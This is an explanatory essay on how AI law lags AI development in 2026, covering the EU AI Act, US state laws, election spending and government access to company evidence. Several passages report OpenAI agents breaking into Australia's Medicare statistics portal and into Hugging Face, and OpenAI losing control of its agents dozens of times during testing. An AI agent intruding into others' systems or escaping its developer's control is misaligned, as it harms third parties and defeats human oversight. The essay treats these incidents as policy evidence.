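OpenAI has released three generations of models since the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and some of the act's main rules still don't apply. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, five months before the act takes full effect. California legislated much faster, although its governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

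Legislators don't have to rewrite a law for every new model. A rule that a person must be able to overrule a welfare decision makes as much sense for GPT-6 as it did for GPT-3. They can also change a bill while they debate it. The EU's member states and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to the AI Act before they passed it.

Putting the act into practice has been harder. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to spell out how companies could comply with the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets benefits. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed most of the rules until December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).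 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act demands too much of companies and that the EU has only put off the problem. If the invented country were in the EU, its carers would have to wait until December 2027 for the act to require human oversight of the AI that refuses them.

### What the laws can make a company do

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, make a company restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. Fines for banned practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, can reach €35 million or 7 percent of revenue (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). But the EU has little power over a model that a company trains in California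 and never offers in Europe.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue only 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

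None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban away before the law was final. The RAISE Act's fines are also small. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

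Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but federal officials kept looking for ways to override the states. That December, California's attorney general joined 23 others in opposing one such attempt, an FCC inquiry into preempting state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

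A bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025 would require companies to submit advanced AI for federal testing before release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a different bill that Anthropic has been circulating. That bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Understaffed legislators may find it convenient to start from a company's draft, though Congress is free to ignore it.

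International agreements are less demanding. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

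### What governments find out, and when

A government that has to show a court that catastrophe is imminent needs evidence, and most of it belongs to AI companies. Three cases from 2026 show how hard that evidence can be to obtain.

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct how the government learned of the breach.

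| What happened | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office finds out | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to a public tip-off address, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

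If a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's had covered this breach, it would have cut the second delay from 29 days to 3. The government would still have waited about 66 days instead of 92, mainly because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done until it searched through billions of past runs. A duty to report therefore achieves little unless companies must also monitor their agents closely enough to detect breaches.

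Parliamentary oversight did work afterwards. An Australian senator asked for the documents, a minister released almost 100 pages, and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027. But Australians can't vote for the American legislators who have the most power over OpenAI.

The second case began in July, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. California opened an investigation in September, demanded documents at the end of that month, and sued on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that the company responded to its demands with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other material of little use (Smalley, *California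 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state's claims rest on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer normally has to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A break-in at another company might not qualify. The older laws let California seek $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The maximum would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations,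 but $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state is also asking for a court order forcing OpenAI to change how it works, which could matter more than either sum.

In the third case, Anthropic invited the scrutiny by giving METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had agreed that Anthropic could remove confidential information and that METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

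METR also reviewed a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold itself, so without METR there might have been no outside check on whether the models had crossed it.

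On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. A week later Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the missing information. METR has therefore seen evidence that an elected parliament has not. White accepted that METR's work is hard to verify without that evidence.

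Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could speed up the race that worries the committee. But Anthropic could show officials the evidence in confidence without publishing it. Drug regulators routinely examine trade secrets that competitors never see, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents about models sold in Europe and keep them confidential. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests Anthropic's models, but it depends on cooperation and has no legal power to demand documents.

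### Company money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes the rules. In the 2026 American midterms, much of their money went through *super PACs*, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. That count is narrower than Schneier and Sanders's, which came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

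The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost, and Leading the Future had helped to elect Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI rules.

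In the general election, Leading the Future spent nearly $5 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest spending on a close race, and that candidate also lost. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combines AI money with the larger sums from the cryptocurrency industry. The side those industries backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. These losses are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Republicans did badly across the country and most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency companies.

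The spending may still have had influence. Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of the general election money went to candidates who were almost certain to win. Such spending doesn't change results, but it may win goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills. Von Knebel warned in *When We Are No Longer Needed* (2025) that concentrated wealth from AI could let companies capture the policy agenda, and they could do that without deciding an election.

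Lobbying is harder to trace than campaign spending. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Bores accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, for mandatory outside audits. Bores is not a neutral source, since OpenAI's president helped defeat him as a candidate. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by auditors and governments. If Bores is right, OpenAI's lobbyists were giving legislators a different message.

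### A few suppliers

Governments also rely on the companies they are supposed to regulate. In a 2024 survey cited by Rachel George and Ian Klaus (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, 64 percent of American federal employees said they used an AI application at least several times a week. A ministry may need years to replace an AI system that its staff and databases depend on. George and Klaus argue that because AI in the United States is mostly private, a few Silicon Valley firms hold immense power.

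A dispute in February 2026 tested whether the US government or an AI company had more power. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, so President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. The government could punish a supplier, but it gave departments such as Defense six months to stop using the company's models.

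The case also suggests that citizens may not always gain when their government controls AI companies. An elected president demanded freedom to use AI in ways that might threaten citizens' rights, and a private company resisted. Citizens would be safer if Congress had set limits on those uses in law, because a company can change its terms or lose the contract to a rival with looser ones.

### What voters want and what they get

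Polls suggest that most Americans want AI regulated. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The same year, Pew found that 58 percent worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Respondents to these questions weren't asked to accept higher prices or weaker defences against China, so support for any particular law could be lower.

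Voters have had the most success with data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) adds that opposition to data centres helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. Through these measures, citizens put a question about AI on the agenda and got a binding answer. But a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, and the vote does not affect what it trains there.

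Congress has been slower to respond. Gilens and Page's study of public opinion and policy used a four-year limit, which would give Congress until 2029 to act on the 2025 surveys. But OpenAI took roughly four years to get from the first version of ChatGPT to GPT-6. A delay that would be normal for pensions or farm subsidies can mean that Congress regulates a technology quite different from the one people were asked about.

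### Whether the law is catching up

Governments are arguably catching up. Five years ago no democracy had a general law on AI, and now the EU can order a company to withdraw a model. Three large American states have passed safety laws, and one of those states has taken OpenAI to court. Some companies are asking for more regulation. White's letter to the British committee mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Governments have often regulated industries only after accidents, and they may do the same with AI.

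The case against this is that the most important choices come before any of these laws takes effect. OpenAI decided to test agents without the safeguards it puts in its public models. After the attack on Hugging Face, it also chose to pause some training, and it could choose when to resume. None of the laws described here would have required it to ask permission first. A regulator can withdraw a faulty product, but it may not be able to undo the effects of an AI that has escaped onto other computers or already helped to build its successor.

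The second reading seems more accurate about the development of the most powerful models, and the first about their sale and use. Yet governments have more power than this gap suggests. The United States could require companies to get permission before training a large model, since the leading American developers, many of their data centres and the designers of their chips are under its jurisdiction. The Trump administration has chosen not to. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. Voters who disagree can elect someone else, which is how control of the agenda is meant to work.

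The timing of elections makes it difficult for the government to steer AI companies. The new Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto, and Americans won't choose their next president until November 2028, eight months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can do its research.
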